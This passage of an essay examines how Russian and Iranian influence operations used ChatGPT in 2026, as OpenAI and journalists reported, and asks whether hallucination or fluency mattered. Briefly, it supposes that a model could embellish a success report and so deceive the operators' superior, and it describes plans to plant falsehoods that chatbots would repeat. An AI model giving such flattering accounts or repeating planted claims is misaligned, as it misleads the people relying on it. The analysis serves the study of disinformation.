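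The formula also leaves out the damage from errors the reviewer misses. That damage is close to zero for a flood of anonymous comments, but for a false institution it could exceed everything saved on writing.

### An institute stocked with real research

The operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 give some idea of how deceivers use models in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website had research articles, a list of eminent contributors and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

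ChatGPT mainly wrote social media posts that linked to the site. The articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and most of them weren't invented. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article on migration came from a respected research institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry, whose name resembles that of one of the real authors.

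Fortune (2026) found that the list of contributors included experts who had died before the institute was founded, and a living author who didn't know the site was using her name. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current or former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI says that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, and that it can't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

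The falsehoods in the promotional posts were requested, but the record doesn't show whether a model hallucinated the wrong names. A person in a hurry could have confused two similar names, and so could another company's model. OpenAI does identify one probable machine error, a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian, and Germans call that coalition the traffic-light coalition, so the phrase looks like a literal machine translation. The clumsy translation gave a clue to the author's language, though it wasn't an invented fact.

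The operation's posts typically got few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of category 3 on a six-point scale that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

### Forged leaks and real researchers

A second Russian operation reached much further. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a campaign in Latin America that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators had ChatGPT write audio scripts and forged documents, and passed the documents off as leaks. Some of this material circulated online, and some of the claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

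Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports, for example, that during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee. The voice claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. In Ecuador, fact-checkers examined a video that falsely claimed the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

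Forging a leaked document is deliberate, so the central claims in those documents and scripts were false by request. ChatGPT might also have added mistakes of its own, such as a wrong job title or department, but the published accounts don't mention any. They also don't say whether ChatGPT wrote the script for the water company recording.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and forgery was only a small part of their use. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place, and a member of the European Parliament responded after a Polish news report. A simple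 lie about the sender led to a real event that journalists could report accurately.

In their reports, the operators also took credit for things they hadn't caused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Published accounts blame the operators for this, which seems right, but a model asked to write up a success could also embellish it and so deceive the operators' own boss.

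Like the Burke campaign, this operation had a research organization, the Social Research Center. But its staff in Latin America were real, and OpenAI believes they didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the center, many with original research.

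Goldstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Russian operators had given themselves away by copying articles and hiring unwitting freelancers, and that language models could make both unnecessary. Yet three years later, with far better models available, one Russian operation filled its site with copied articles and another hired unwitting researchers. Perhaps the operators were used to working that way, or perhaps they wanted to avoid hallucination, since the facts and references in copied and original research are mostly real. OpenAI's reports don't discuss their motives.

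### Journalists who did not exist

The operators of the Iranian campaign in the October report posed as seven invented journalists and offered online publications articles about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the messages to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, most of which were small or medium-sized.

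Their reach was small by some measures but not by others. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and OpenAI found little response to the social media comments that the operators also generated. But Antoniuk notes that one of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook. OpenAI put the comments in category 2, but it put the articles in category 4 because real publications had accepted them. The Russian campaign in Latin America was in category 5, the highest OpenAI has reported for any operation it has disrupted.

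The seven identities were deliberate inventions. The published accounts don't list false claims in the articles, so we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT hallucinated any. An opinionated article about a war can mislead without containing a false date, and the main deception here was again about the author. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. On that view, the model gave them fluency, and factual invention contributed little or nothing.

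None of these cases shows a hallucination helping or exposing an operation. This is only weak evidence that hallucination is unimportant, because OpenAI sees how people use its own tools but has little reason to check every minor fact in a propaganda article. It also reports only the operations it catches, so its reports would omit an operation that exposed itself through an invented source but never came to OpenAI's attention.

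### Who checks, and how soon

The errors on the Burke Institute's website made OpenAI's account of the campaign easy to confirm, but they didn't expose the institute. Anyone could have found them with a search engine. Yet OpenAI knew of no earlier report on the campaign when it published its own in August 2026, although the articles it sampled dated from September 2025 onwards. OpenAI's investigation began with the AI-generated posts. After OpenAI published its report, Fortune found the dead experts within two days.

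Fact-checkers also can't check everything. Suppose a fact-check takes three hours and costs $90. The same money would buy 1,000 posts at 9 cents each. This comparison overstates the imbalance, because the posts may all repeat one claim and most of them may go unread. Fact-checkers can wait to see which claims spread and check only those, but then their checks usually come late.

A delay in correcting a false claim matters most when the claim has to work only for a short time. People in La Paz who heard that their water was about to be cut off could have started filling containers within the hour, long before any denial reached them. A false institution has to survive for months or years, and each new article gives somebody another chance to look closely. Slow checking is therefore a greater threat to a false institution than to a rumour, and an invented detail does little harm to a rumour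 that will be useless the next day anyway.

A denial can help the deceiver as well as hurt them. It corrects people who hear it and trust the government, but it also brings the claim to people who had missed it. Johnson treats fact-checks and official denials as signs that a campaign has reached a mainstream audience. No study of these campaigns measured how many people believed the claims before and after the denials, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

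### The trust that accuracy earns

As models improve, their remaining errors could also become more dangerous, because people who find a chatbot reliable may stop checking it. Goldstein and colleagues warned that users might rely too much on AI tools that help them judge information.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues. Among people who received feedback, 67% gave up a confident, correct answer for the adviser's when the adviser had been right before, compared with 21% when it had been wrong.

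Suppose these percentages applied to a chatbot before and after an improvement. If it originally gave 10 false answers per 100 questions and users accepted 21% of them, they would accept about two false answers. If the improved version gave only four false answers but users accepted 67% of them, they would accept nearly three. If it gave two, they would accept about 1.3. Errors would have to fall by more than two-thirds before users were better off.

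That result is close to a worst case, because the experiment compared an adviser that had always been right with one that had always been wrong. An improvement from 90% to 96% accuracy should change people's trust in a chatbot much less. Participants who got no feedback showed no clear preference for the better adviser. Many people never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right, and for them, fewer errors should simply mean fewer false beliefs.

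A propagandist who uses a chatbot to write posts doesn't gain this trust, because readers don't know which model wrote the text, or that any model did. To benefit from it, the propagandist has to get other people's chatbots to repeat the falsehood.

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and European sanctions. The files include plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence both people and AI chatbots. A chatbot that repeated a false claim from one of these sites would be relying on a source rather than guessing, so training it to say "I don't know" would not prevent the error. A program that checked the chatbot's answer against the cited page might mark the claim as supported. The files are evidence of what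 the firm intended, but they don't establish how often chatbots have repeated its claims.
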